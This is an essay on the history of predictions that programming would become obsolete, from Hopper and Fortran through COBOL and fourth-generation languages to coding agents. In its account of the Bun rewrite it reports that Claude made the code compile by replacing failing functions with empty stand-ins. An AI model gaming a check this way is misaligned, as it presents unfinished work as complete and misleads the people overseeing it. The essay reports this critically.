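# The future of programming: what forecasters have predicted, how past forecasts fared, and what may replace hand-written code

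## What would it mean for programming to become outdated?

Computer programming means giving a computer instructions detailed enough for it to carry out a task. A computer's processor executes only machine code, which consists of numeric instructions for very small operations, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. Few people write machine code today. Programmers mostly write in high-level languages such as Python or C++, in which each statement stands for many machine instructions, and many now ask an AI system to write those statements. Since the 1950s people have predicted that programming would soon become easy enough for anybody, or would disappear. Their predictions are hard to compare because "programming" covers several kinds of work and forecasters have had different ones in mind.

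### From a wish to machine code

Suppose a teacher wants the average of a class's marks. This wish leaves several details open. The teacher may want the mean or the median, and a pupil who missed the test may count as zero or not at all. If every pupil missed it, there are no marks to average.

A specification settles these points by stating what a program must do, but not how. Here, the program must leave out absent pupils, add up the remaining marks, divide by the number of marks, and report that no average exists if there are none. Only the teacher, or someone who asks the teacher, can write this specification, because nobody else knows how the school treats absences.

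Next comes source code, the program text that people or AI systems write and change. In the language C, with the absent pupils already removed, the core might look like this:

```c
double total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
    total = total + marks[i];
return total / count;
```

The program starts a running total at zero, adds each mark in turn and divides by the count. If the count is zero, the last line divides zero by zero, which on ordinary hardware produces a special value meaning "not a number" instead of the report the specification requires. A careful programmer prevents this bug by adding a check before that line.

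A compiler then translates the source code into machine code while preserving its defined meaning. On the processors in most desktop PCs, the addition in the third line might become a single instruction. In assembly language, which gives machine instructions readable names, that instruction is `addsd xmm0, [rdi+rax*8]`. The processor receives it as five bytes: F2 0F 58 04 C7. The compiler assigned the running total a place inside the processor, so the C programmer didn't have to. Programmers call this hiding of detail "abstraction." The compiler has no information about schools, though, so it translates the version with the bug just as it does the corrected one.

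A large language model, an AI system trained on text and usually code, can take over writing the source code. *How coding agents work*, by the software developer Willison, explains that such a model continues the text it is given, so a line describing a Python function for downloading a file leads it to write that function. The model can't run code by itself. A coding agent adds a program that tells the model which tools it can use, such as one for running commands. When the model's output requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In the example of the teacher's marks, the model might write the function, request a run on an empty list, receive "not a number" back and add the missing check. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* treats the ability to run code as the defining feature of a coding agent, because it lets the agent work towards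 software that demonstrably functions.

A language model that writes code from English differs from a compiler because an English sentence usually permits many programs. A C compiler has a definite meaning to preserve, since the C standard fixes what a C program means. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) had an AI tool generate code several times from one written specification, and the code varied. Böckeler made the results more repeatable by making the specification increasingly precise, which is some of the work that programmers do when they write code.

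### Three claims that forecasters run together

Somebody who predicts the end of programming may mean any of these:

- People will stop writing code.
- Code will stop being the thing people maintain.
- Programmers will no longer be needed.

Each can come true while the others stay false, and there are real cases.

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated Bun from the language Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust ones. Then as many as 64 copies of Claude ran at a time, some writing code and others checking it for faults. After 11 days the new version passed the whole test suite, and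 Sumner merged it into the team's shared source code. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers would have needed a year, but nobody tested that estimate, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

The Bun team still maintains code, though people wrote very little of it. Sumner had the Rust follow the old Zig closely so that colleagues could find their way around it, and he read much of it side by side with the original. The team has since fixed 19 known faults that the translation introduced. The work also still needed a programmer. At one stage Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, and Claude did this by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This met the instruction but defeated its purpose, and someone who understood the purpose had to change the instructions.

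Bun was also a favourable case. A translation starts with a working program that shows what the new one must do, and Bun's test suite makes over a million separate checks. Hardly any new project begins with a specification that complete.

The guidance software for NASA's Orion spacecraft is an older and better example of code that people stopped maintaining. *Orion GN&C Model Based Development* (Jackson and Henry, 2012) described the work well before coding agents existed. Engineers at NASA and its contractors drew the guidance algorithms as diagrams in Simulink, where boxes stand for operations and lines carry data between them. Another tool generated C++ from the diagrams, and the team expected well over 100,000 lines of it. When tests showed that an algorithm needed changing, the designers changed the diagram.

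This did reduce the need for some programmers. Tech Briefs, a magazine that covers NASA engineering, reported that the flight software team was much smaller because its members no longer coded algorithms by hand. But the project still needed people to design the algorithms, integrate the generated code into the rest of the flight software, and write custom tools, because Simulink as sold could not handle a project of that size. The team also generated flight code only for the individual algorithms, and used the larger diagrams that connected them just for simulation.

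OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025), a glossary entry that borrows its wording from a well-known software licence, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications". By that definition, the Orion diagrams were the source code, and the C++ was an intermediate product. The claim about maintenance is therefore a forecast that people will maintain something other than program text of the kind shown above. It can be tested by looking at what people edit when they want the software to behave differently.

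Forecasters now expect written specifications to replace code as what people maintain. Böckeler distinguishes three ways of using specifications. A team may write a specification before the agent starts and then drop it. It may keep the specification and update it alongside code that people still edit. Or people may edit only the specification and never touch the code, which Böckeler calls "spec-as-source". *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) uses the same three levels. Only spec-as-source fulfils the forecast. Böckeler tried three tools in 2025, and spec-as-source was being explored in one of them. That tool paired each specification with a single code file, which carried a comment warning people not to edit it. So the popularity of writing specifications for agents is weak evidence that people have stopped maintaining code.

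Programming could also disappear as an occupation while people still write code. A firm whose accountants build everything they need in spreadsheets employs no programmers, but its staff still write and maintain formulas. *The Many Ends of Programming* (Myers, 2025) similarly distinguishes wanting nobody to be a programmer from wanting everybody to be able to program.

Whether programmers stay in demand depends on how much software people want as well as on how fast each programmer can produce it. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who expects the occupation to survive, gives a hypothetical example. If AI makes each programmer ten times as productive and the opportunities for useful software grow twentyfold, the world needs twice as many programmers. If those opportunities grow only fivefold, it needs half as many. O'Reilly has no measurement behind the twentyfold figure, so his example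 cannot establish whether the world will need more programmers or fewer. Because the answer depends on demand for software, even strong evidence about who writes the code cannot by itself establish how many programmers will have work.

### Analysis, programming, coding and debugging

People in the 1950s divided the work of programming differently, and their forecasts make little sense unless you know how. Grace Hopper, who directed programming research at the maker of the UNIVAC computer, described the division in a talk, *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (1955). Analysis meant defining the problem completely, and was done by a mathematician, an engineer or a specialist in business methods. Programming meant adapting that definition to a particular machine and drawing a detailed flow chart, a diagram of the steps in order. Coding meant turning the flow chart into the machine's own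 instructions. Debugging meant finding the mistakes. In the example of the teacher's marks, the analyst would decide what to do about absent pupils, the programmer would plan how the marks get into the machine and in what order it handles them, and the coder would write the instructions.

Hopper was promoting automatic coding, an early name for what compilers and similar tools do, while IBM was still developing Fortran. She said it could cut the time from flow chart to running program from weeks to minutes, and that the only bugs left would be those "in the logic of the original statement". It would not change analysis, programming and problem definition, which she said took 85% of preparation time, while coding and debugging took 15%. She gave no source for the split, but if it was roughly right, a compiler that eliminated coding and debugging would have shortened preparation by about 15%.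 Hopper warned that telling a computer to "write my payroll checks" and pushing a button was still science fiction.

A committee that Hopper chaired published the *First Glossary of Programming Terminology* (Adams, Backus and colleagues, 1954), which stated that programming "consists of planning and coding". The committee reserved the term "automatic programming" for techniques in which the computer helps with the planning too. Others used it loosely for any tool that produced code, and historians now use it for the whole effort to have computers produce programs from higher-level descriptions. Today most people use "coding" and "programming" interchangeably, so readers can easily mistake an old forecast about coding for one about the entire job.

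Hopper also spoke of coders as people, whom the computer might someday replace. There is reason to doubt that many such people existed. In the usual account, which appears in *Multiple Meanings of a Flowchart*, an analyst drew the flow chart and a programmer or "coder" then translated it, which was a fairly routine task. The historians Bullynck and De Mol (2023), in *The Myth of the Coder*, searched records from the 1950s and found almost no evidence that these were separate jobs. In 1951, a UNIVAC company representative was asked how many programmers and coders the machine needed, and answered that the company did not distinguish between them. At a 1954 conference at MIT, 8 of more than 50 participants said that their groups made the distinction, and only one company, Douglas Aircraft, applied it strictly. The US Department of Labor's 1959 list of 13 data-processing occupations did not include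 coders. It did include a "coding clerk", who converted items from reports into codes for the machine to process but wrote no instructions.

Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann separated planning from coding in an influential report of the late 1940s. In *The Myth of the Coder*, Bullynck and De Mol trace this scheme to the army's hand calculation of firing tables, where mathematicians prepared worksheets and human computers filled them in. A team working with the early computer ENIAC tried the same split with some success, so a few people probably did work mainly as coders. But the idea that coding was a common occupation seems to owe a lot to advertising. Bullynck and De Mol counted how often the word "coder" appeared in trade magazines between 1954 and 1960, and found that three 1955 articles by Hopper and her team accounted for 60% of the uses. They argue that automatic coding was easier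 to sell if it replaced somebody, and they connect that sales pitch to recent predictions such as Matt Welsh's 2023 essay on the end of programming. This history does not make the recent predictions wrong, but it is a good reason to check that the workers a forecast says will be replaced exist in the numbers it implies.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires stating its claim, population, measure and date, then judging each part separately. The prediction of "weeks to minutes" in Hopper's talk has a measure (elapsed time from flow chart to running program) and a population (problems that suit the compiler's library), so early users' records could confirm or refute it. Her remark that automatic coding "may, someday, replace the coder" has no date, and few coders existed when she made it. Nothing could have shown it to be false, so it deserves little credit if it now looks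 true.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that within twelve months AI might be "writing essentially all the code". That would mean people stop writing code by March 2026. Myers points out that a general audience reads more into this than software engineers do, because engineers know that writing code is only part of the job. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The outcome could easily differ between an AI company, a games studio and a hospital's software supplier, and Myers expects it to vary by field. Amodei also did not say how to measure the share of code written by AI. Counting every line that AI systems generate would include a lot of code that people throw away, which a count of merged code would exclude. Because he said "might", the forecast cannot be proved wrong, so we can only judge whether it happened, for whom, and how late. Even if it came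 true in full, people might still maintain the code, and companies might still employ programmers.

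## What did the first compilers promise, and what did they deliver?

The compilers of the 1950s are a good first test of forecasts about programming because their makers wrote down what they expected, partly in numbers, and some customers recorded the results.

### Programming before Fortran

In the early 1950s almost every programmer wrote machine code or assembly language. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built Fortran, called this work "a black art" in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976). He remembered it as fun, largely because the machines were so awkward. A programmer had a problem, a machine manual and perhaps a small library of subroutines, ready-made code for common calculations. Nobody could adapt other people's programs, because they were unreadable. IBM's SSEC, a vast calculator that ran from about 1948 to 1952, could store only 150 numbers or instructions, so it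 read the rest from punched paper tape glued into loops. One SSEC job ran correctly for many cycles and then began to fail intermittently. Someone eventually found that the tape had a twist, which made it a Möbius strip, so the machine read each number backwards on every second turn.

According to Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, "automatic programming" meant only this to many programmers in 1954: they could write short names in place of numeric codes and memory addresses. To others it meant fetching subroutines from a library. The most popular systems made a computer behave like a more convenient one, with instructions for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with numbers that may be fractional, very large or very small), but they typically slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. At MIT, Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a compiler that accepted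 algebraic equations, and it also caused a tenfold slowdown.

The computer scientist David Parnas thought that "automatic programming" had always just meant programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time (quoted in Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023, *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise*). His description fits the 1950s well.

### What Hopper and IBM promised

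In her 1955 talk, Hopper left analysis and programming to people and gave the computer most of the coding. She thought automatic coding could still help analysts by offering a stock of tested subroutines, and programmers by offering generators, which are programs that write routine parts such as sorting. It would prevent coding errors because it built each program from library routines that people had already checked.

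The A-2 compiler, built by Hopper's group, had produced some finished programs in three minutes and others in as many as eighteen. Those times seem to cover only the machine's share of the work, since somebody still had to write the compiler's input, which Backus remembered as clumsy. They are therefore weak support for Hopper's promise to cut programming time from "weeks to minutes".

IBM made more ambitious claims in a preliminary report of November 1954, which described Fortran to prospective customers for its next large computer, the 704. IBM said that Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and that customers would solve problems for less than half the cost. It also said that compiled programs would run about as fast as hand-written ones, and that more people would be able to use the machine, with less training. Moving programs to future IBM computers would also be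 cheaper, it said, because each would have a similar translator.

The cost promise rested on IBM's estimate of how a customer spent each dollar on an average problem. Slightly less than 25 cents went to analysis and programming, slightly more than 25 cents to paying people to code and debug, about 25 cents to machine time for debugging, and about 25 cents to running the finished program. If Fortran removed all the coding and debugging, the job would cost just under 50 cents. Almost any coding and debugging that remained would push the cost above 50 cents. If a quarter of it remained, it would add about 12.5 cents, and the job would cost about 62.5 cents.

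IBM's budget is hard to reconcile with Hopper's. IBM attributed two-thirds of the money spent before the final run (50 of 75 cents) to coding and debugging, while Hopper attributed only 15% of preparation time to them. One figure is for money and the other for time, but that doesn't explain the gap, because IBM also said that coding and debugging usually took more than three-quarters of the total elapsed time. Neither IBM nor Hopper gave any data. Backus later explained that IBM's view of the costs followed from salaries, staff numbers and computer rents, and that debugging took between a quarter and half of a computer's time. The 1954 budget assumed half. So even customers who believed that IBM could build a perfect compiler had no firm basis for predicting how much it would save them.

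### One statement and the steps it replaced

Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, introduced the language with a statement that calculates one solution of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

Here `**` means "to the power of" and `SQRTF` is a library routine for square roots. Someone coding by hand might have written the following steps, each of them roughly one machine instruction:

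1. Fetch B.
2. Divide it by 2.
3. Store the result in a spare place, H.
4. Fetch A.
5. Multiply it by C.
6. Store the product in another spare place, T.
7. Fetch H.
8. Multiply it by H.
9. Subtract T.
10. Call the square-root routine.
11. Subtract H.
12. Divide by A.
13. Store the answer in ROOT.

The hand coder also had to find room in memory for H and T and make sure nothing else overwrote them. The Fortran compiler did this. It calculated B/2 once, though it occurs twice, and squared the result by multiplying instead of calling a slower routine for general powers. But it could not check whether this was the equation the engineer needed to solve.

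Thirteen steps is more than usual. Backus's *Automatic Programming* (1958), which reported on Fortran's first year and a half of use, gave an average of seven machine instructions per statement, not counting subroutines. Some popular accounts suggest a far larger saving. Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* says that about 50 Fortran statements could replace 1,000 assembly instructions. That closely resembles a single job from the 1957 paper, in which 47 statements produced about 1,000 instructions, or about 21 each. Backus and colleagues warned that one job chosen by a system's own developers is seldom a good measure of the system.

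### Why speed decided the matter

Programmers particularly doubted the promise about speed. In *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus told a 1978 conference that almost all of them had firmly believed no automatic system could come close to hand-written code. The session's chairman, JAN Lee, admitted that he too had steadfastly resisted algebraic languages. Backus attributed much of this resistance to pride. He wrote that many programmers saw themselves as a priesthood guarding mysteries "too complex for ordinary mortals", and that some professionals had even objected to letting people use decimal numbers.

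Programmers' scepticism about Fortran probably came less from pride than from experience. They had used automatic systems that made programs five or ten times slower, and had heard promoters talk as if clumsy systems could understand what users wanted. Backus blamed the priesthood for ignoring Laning and Zierler's compiler, but that compiler ran on a one-of-a-kind machine and made programs ten times slower, which would have limited its appeal anyway. By 1978 Backus himself thought the scepticism about Fortran had been reasonable.

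By IBM's budget, a compiler that cut coding and debugging to a quarter would reduce the cost of a dollar's worth of work to 62.5 cents, provided the compiled program ran as fast as hand-written code. If the program took twice as long to run, the final run would cost 50 cents instead of 25, and the total would rise to 87.5 cents. If it took five times as long, the total would be $1.625, and coding by hand would be cheaper.

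The design of the 704 made this harder. On earlier machines, programs spent most of their time in slow floating-point subroutines, which hid other inefficiencies. If a program spent 90 seconds on floating-point work and 10 seconds on everything else, a poor compiler that doubled the 10 seconds would make the program 10% slower. The 704 had built-in floating-point arithmetic that was about ten times faster, so the 90 seconds would become 9, and the same compiler would make the program about 50% slower. Backus believed that if Fortran's programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones in its first months, customers might well reject it.

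His team therefore treated the language as the easy part and put most of its effort into producing efficient output. For example, calculating the memory address of an entry in a table of numbers with the obvious formula takes a multiplication each time. A skilled programmer would avoid this by adding a fixed amount to the previous address, and the Fortran compiler did the same when a loop moved through the table in regular steps. It rearranged some programs so radically that the team suspected mistakes until they studied the output and found it was correct.

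This work took much longer than planned. In late 1954 the team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and Backus recalled that the estimate stayed at six months until the team released it in April 1957.

The first compilers did deliver the speed. In 1958 Backus reported that users found Fortran programs about as fast as hand-coded ones. He gave no timings and was describing his own product, so his customers' behavior is better evidence. George Ryckman, who supervised the IBM 704 at General Motors Research, recalled in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that Fortran made up 40% of its workload within eight months, and that a large fraction of this was work that staff had converted from assembly language. They would hardly have converted working programs if the Fortran versions had been several times slower.

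Backus and Heising (1964) noted in *FORTRAN* that the 704 compiler took about a minute to translate a program consisting of the single word STOP. That delay mattered for small programs that people meant to run once, but Fortran was clearly the better choice for larger scientific jobs. When somebody asked in 1978 why such a sceptical audience had adopted Fortran so quickly, Backus answered that "mainly it was economics", according to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*.

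### How much money Fortran saved

The best-known figure for Fortran's early success is that it produced more than half of the machine instructions at about sixty installations. Backus took the number of installations from the records of SHARE, the 704 users' organisation, and the share of instructions from "recent reports of usage". In his summary he wrote only that Fortran was "thought" to produce this share. A separate survey of 26 installations in April 1958 found that over half used Fortran for more than half of their problems, and almost all used it for something. These figures cover only 704s, and the sixty installations were those equipped to use Fortran, so Haldar is wrong to claim that Fortran produced half of all the code running on IBM computers.

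Evidence about cost was scarcer, because most installations did not keep accurate records. One exception was the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and had tracked staff and machine time for many jobs. Backus reported its finding that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as with assembly language. Cost per instruction would be misleading if the compiler produced more instructions than necessary, but he said that Fortran and hand-coded programs for the same job were about equally long. A bigger problem is that the company compared one set of jobs written in Fortran with a different set written in assembly language. If its staff used Fortran for the jobs that suited it best, the saving on an average job would have been smaller.

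General Motors, an IBM customer, made its own measurements of Fortran's savings. Twenty years later, drawing on memory and old records, Ryckman said that Fortran had cut programming and coding effort there to between a fifth and a tenth of its earlier level. The combined staff and machine cost of programming, compiling and debugging fell by a factor of 2.5, he said. The second figure is more useful for checking IBM's promise, because IBM's budget also included machine time.

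The table below applies each estimate to IBM's 1954 budget, leaving the costs of analysis and of the final run unchanged.

| Coding and debugging cost that remains | Where the figure comes from | Cost of a job that used to cost $1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | Promise by IBM, 1954 | Just under 50 cents |
| Less than one-fifth | Expectation stated by Backus and colleagues, 1957 | Less than 60 cents |
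| One-quarter | Service Bureau Corporation records, reported by Backus, 1958 | 62.5 cents |
| Two-fifths | General Motors measurements, reported by Ryckman, 1978 | 70 cents |

On IBM's own budget, then, Fortran saved customers roughly a third of the cost of a job rather than the promised half. Some customers may have saved more. Backus put programming and debugging at between half and three-quarters of the total cost when people coded by hand. At three-quarters, cutting them to a quarter of their former cost would reduce a one-dollar job to about 44 cents.

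Customers used some of the savings to write more and larger programs. Ryckman said that programs at General Motors grew so large and complex that nobody could compare them directly with the old ones. He estimated that the computer's workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the original programming group had still been writing all the programs in assembly language.

### Coding shrank, but debugging survived

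Whether Fortran "virtually eliminated" coding depends on what coding means. In Hopper's narrow sense, the compiler was coding around half of the instructions on the 704s by 1958. Many programmers had stopped writing machine instructions, but the Fortran statements they wrote were still code, so the claim that people would stop writing code would have been false.

Debugging did not come close to disappearing. The 1954 report made no special provision for finding errors in Fortran formulas. According to Backus, it suggested instead that someone check a program by working backwards from the formulas to the specification. He called the team "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. An early customer, a Westinghouse laboratory, apparently received the compiler as an unlabelled box of punched cards and worked out how to start it by trial and error. The first thing it printed was an error message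 about a missing comma in a statement in the laboratory's test program. Other messages were less helpful. Ryckman remembered that the compiler reported a missing parenthesis as a "nonzero level reduction".

Even the job the Fortran team chose to publicise went wrong at first. The programmer took a one-day course, spent four hours writing the 47 statements, waited six minutes for the compiler, and got incorrect results. He found the faulty statement by studying the output, rewrote it and compiled again. Backus and colleagues reported his guess that the same job might have taken three days to code by hand, plus an unknown time to debug. That saving, from days to hours, is large but smaller than Hopper's weeks to minutes.

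Hopper's forecast about bugs was more accurate than IBM's. She correctly expected errors in the logic of the original statement to survive, but she did not allow for slips such as the missing comma, or for faults in the compiler itself, which kept the Fortran team busy with telegrams and phone calls until late summer 1957.

### Opening the machine to more people

The promise of wider access held up better. General Motors Research had 15 to 20 full-time programmers, who could not keep up with demand, and it trained people from other groups to write their own Fortran. Ryckman said those groups accounted for more of the early Fortran workload than conversions of old programs did. But most of these new users were engineers and scientists who already knew the mathematics. IBM had counted on that, since it said that people who knew mathematics already knew much of what they needed to use Fortran.

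IBM's expectation about future machines also came true. By 1958 the smaller IBM 650 had Fortran translators, and 265 installations had asked for one, although Backus did not know how much they used it. Twenty years later, Fortran still accounted for half of the work on General Motors Research's three large IBM computers.

Neither Hopper nor IBM said that programmers would become unnecessary. Hopper proposed to release the coder "to become a programmer" rather than replace him. Mohammadi and colleagues write that people hailed Fortran, COBOL and similar languages as the end of the need for programmers, but they quote no one who said so at the time. If anyone did make that forecast, it failed. The history *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* describes worries about finding programmers in the 1950s and a worldwide shortage of information technology workers in the 1990s.

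### COBOL and the inexperienced programmer

Fortran suited people who thought in formulas. Hopper expected business computing to need a separate language close to plain English. She also saw that this would be difficult, because "sin x" means the same thing everywhere but "gross pay" would probably need a different subroutine at every installation.

COBOL, which a committee designed in 1959 and 1960, was the most important attempt at such a language. A line of it might read:

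```
SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY.
```

The essay *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026) quotes a record of the committee's aims. Its members agreed unanimously that more people should be able to program and wanted a language "suitable for inexperienced programmers", even if it was less powerful. Some people went further and hoped that managers would read COBOL programs and perhaps write them.

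Companies trained new programmers, rather than managers, to write COBOL. Haldar cites a retrospective account in which ordinary people became useful COBOL programmers after a few months. Haldar also describes a 1965 management briefing in which the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still write more efficient code than COBOL produced, but asked how many such people an average installation had or needed. For the many companies that could not hire experts, the realistic alternative to COBOL was mediocre assembly code or no program at all. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes figures for how many newcomers learned COBOL. They suggest that the committee achieved its stated aim, because inexperienced people did learn to write programs, although they still had to train as programmers.

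COBOL has lasted far longer than most of its users could have expected. The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of the COBOL standard in 2023. In April 2020, when pandemic unemployment claims overloaded New Jersey's ageing computer systems, the governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL.

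## Why did tools meant to replace programmers in the 1980s and later fall short?

COBOL let companies train newcomers as programmers, but by 1980 companies wanted more programs than their programmers could write. James Martin, a British consultant who wrote popular books on computing, thought non-programmers should write many of them. *Application development without programmers* (Martin, 1982) popularised the term "fourth-generation language" for a tool that lets people state the report, screen or query they want instead of the steps to produce it. Martin counted machine language as the first generation, assembly language as the second, and COBOL and its contemporaries as the third.

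Martin's argument was narrower than his book's title suggested. According to *Fourth Generation Programming Languages* (Jacobson, 1986), Martin saw a trend toward development without *professional* programmers, in which systems analysts, business consultants and end users would increasingly create programs. Because this forecast was about who would write programs, it could come true even if professional programmers stayed busy.

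### Too many requests and too few programmers

The shortage that Martin wanted to solve was real. *Replacing Old Applications* (1983), an issue of EDP Analyzer, a newsletter for computing managers, described departments with perhaps two years of new work waiting and said that many spent 70% of their programming effort maintaining old programs. In *A Survey of Automatic Code Generating Software*, O'Brien (1988) explained that this got worse over time because the people who wrote a program usually had to maintain it too, so each finished program left fewer people to write the next one. Users also had an "invisible" backlog of requests they never made because the queue looked hopeless, which O'Brien thought might be as large as the official one.

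By 1985 Martin was arguing that application development had to become 100 times more productive within ten years to keep up with the growth in computing power, and that this could not happen with COBOL or Pascal. According to figures Jacobson also took from Martin, fourth-generation languages typically made simple commercial jobs 10 times more productive, and the best documented gain was 80 times, still less than Martin said was necessary.

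More computing doesn't require proportionally more programming, because copying a program costs almost nothing. When ten thousand firms buy the same payroll package, they add a lot of computing and very little programming. Martin's hundredfold figure seems to assume that the two grow in proportion.

Others were blunter than Martin. *Want to be a programmer?*, a New Zealand newspaper article from August 1983, reported a Dr Boswell's view that 38 programming aids were available to "help get rid of programmers". Boswell expected the remaining programmers to be fewer and smarter, and to do the "nastier jobs".

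### How a short request became a report

Horowitz, Kemper and Narasimhan (1983), in *An Analysis of Application Generators*, explained how the tools worked. An application generator combined a fourth-generation language with a database and with facilities for designing reports and graphs. To list every employee's name and salary, a user typed:

```
file EMPLOYEES
list NAME SALARY
```

In a language like Pascal, a programmer would have to open the file, set up a loop that runs once per employee, fetch each record, pick out the two fields, print them and close the file. The generator did all of this itself. It could also produce a summary from a request such as this one, which simplifies an example in the paper:

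```
report
file SALES
list by CUSTOMER
     across YEAR
     sum(UNITS)
where YEAR in 1980..1982
end report
```

The word `by` specifies one row per customer, and `across` specifies one column per year. The system finds the sales records, discards those from other years, sorts the rest into groups, adds up the units in each group and prints a table with headings. It can do this because someone, usually a database administrator, has already described the sales file to it, including the name, type and heading of every field.

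Requests for less standard calculations looked more like ordinary programs. In another of the paper's examples, the user had to write an "if ... else" rule to compare profits with and without a discount. The text says that orders of more than 200 units get 10% off, but the printed program reverses the rule, charging large orders full price and giving everybody else the discount. An application generator would have run this program and produced a report with wrong figures, because both versions are valid requests. Only somebody who knew the company's discount policy could tell which one was correct.

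Sellers often described these languages as "nonprocedural", meaning that users said what they wanted and the system worked out how to do it. The US National Bureau of Standards tried to define fourth-generation languages in *A Functional Model for Fourth Generation Languages* (Fisher, 1986). The report listed the functions such a tool should provide, and deliberately left out both "nonprocedural" and the popular claim of a 10-to-1 gain in productivity. Fisher argued that no existing product was nonprocedural if the term meant that the order of statements made no difference. The 10-to-1 claim usually rested on counting lines of code, and Fisher pointed out that code one programmer writes quickly can be another's "maintenance nightmare".

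### What users managed to build

Some users did build their own systems. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981) described the 13-person office of the American Society of Corporate Secretaries, where the administrator of member services used a tool called CREATE to set up files on some 2,500 members himself. He later added files for seminars and surveys. At Scholastic, a publisher of classroom magazines, a vice-president of market research produced a set of sales reports in less than a week. He and the sales manager revised the reports together at a terminal, so nobody had to specify them in advance. He thought conventional programming would probably have taken months. However, he was not a typical end user, because he had once run the company's data processing.

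IBM Canada did this on a larger scale. EDP Analyzer's *Supporting End User Programming* (1981) reported that more than 800 of its employees were writing their own queries and small programs, accounting for a quarter of the company's computer use. Eleven analysts taught and helped them but wrote no programs for them. Meanwhile, the share of effort that the company's information systems division spent on maintenance fell from 70% to 32%. The newsletter did not separate the effect of user programming from other causes, so it's hard to say how much it contributed to that fall.

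Programmers at Lincoln National Life, an insurance company, were building an accounting system in COBOL that they expected to take sixteen work-months. One of them built a working version in two weeks with a fourth-generation language, and the accounting department spent the next three weeks using it and asking for changes. When the COBOL system arrived, the accountants disliked it because it lacked those changes. This is good evidence that the tool was fast, but not that it could replace programmers, since a professional programmer was using it.

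*EDP Analyzer* looked for companies that had made user programming work, so its cases provide little evidence of how often user programming failed. Most of the programs were also small. The newsletter said it had heard no supporter of the idea suggest that users should take over the larger, more complex applications.

In the early 1980s, staff at Irving Trust, a New York bank, found it easy to write code in FOCUS, a fourth-generation language, but did not foresee much of the other work their system needed. They wanted to replace a COBOL system that tracked customers' transactions, but could not describe the new one well enough for the computing department to build it, so they built it themselves, working part-time for about 15 months. They had not expected to need security features, or to have auditors examine the system because it might one day produce bills for customers. They also had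 to split the data among a dozen monthly databases and two others because there were so many transactions, and keeping these databases consistent was harder than they had anticipated.

The system eventually met the users' needs, and they maintained it. According to the newsletter, this approach was probably the only way to replace the old system, because the users discovered what they wanted by trying things out. But the new system's monthly run used more computer time than the computing department wanted, and the bank was not inclined to encourage the approach for other systems with large databases.

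New Jersey's vehicle registration system went much worse. *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), a report by the market research firm INPUT, recounted how a consulting company built the system in a fourth-generation language for $6.5 million. The state had specified 1,000 terminals and responses within three to five seconds, but with only 200 terminals connected, some responses took more than five minutes. Clerks could not keep up even with overtime, and renewal notices went to the wrong drivers. The state stopped its police from citing people for driving unregistered cars because the records were unreliable.

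The vendor said it had warned the consultants against using the language for this job, and that they should have written about a fifth of the subsystems in COBOL. It had earlier advertised that the language could do virtually anything COBOL could. INPUT suspected that the database design slowed responses more than the language did. If so, rewriting parts of the system in COBOL would not have been enough to fix it, and the case is better evidence of poor design than of a bad language.

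Fisher gave a more general reason why large systems caused trouble. A fourth-generation language saves work by making decisions for the user, such as how to store a file or lay out a page. When an application needs a different decision, the user may have no way to express it. Most of these languages therefore worked well up to some vague level of complexity, beyond which people found a lower-level language easier to use.

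### How much faster coding could save

In *The Opportunities of Fourth Generation Languages* (1983), INPUT said that the languages reduced both visible and invisible backlogs. But its 1985 review was subtitled "Potential Unrealized" and included a calculation that applies to any tool for faster coding. Coding and testing made up about 15% of an application's lifetime cost, so even making them instant could not save more than that. A tool that did this work in a fifth of the time would reduce the 15% to 3%, saving 12% of the total. At Martin's typical gain of 10 to 1, the saving would be 13.5%, and at 80 to 1 it would be 14.8%.

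INPUT estimated that maintenance made up about 60% of the lifetime cost and thought that fourth-generation languages did little to reduce it. This assumption affects the total saving more than the speed of coding does. Horowitz and colleagues expected maintenance to become easier, because people would change a short request instead of a long program. If that halved the cost of maintenance, it would save another 30% of the lifetime cost, raising the total saving from 12% to 42%.

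Neither INPUT nor Horowitz and colleagues measured this, and the cases give mixed evidence. New Jersey had to have its new system rebuilt, but users at the food company General Mills maintained their new financial system themselves. The company's staff and an outside software firm had spent 15 months replacing nine old systems with a ready-made accounting package, which the firm tailored with a matching application generator. The generator included terms such as "post" and "summarize", so it suited accounting, but the newsletter's informants warned that it might not suit stock control.

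### From requests to diagrams

CASE tools, which spread in the second half of the 1980s, were designed to cover more than coding. An analyst drew diagrams of how a company's data was related, showing for instance that one customer can place many orders, and of how the data moved between tasks. The more ambitious tools stored these diagrams in a central database and generated database definitions and COBOL programs from them. INPUT's *Towards the Fifth Generation* (1988) put the market for application development products and services, including CASE tools, at $2.5 billion.

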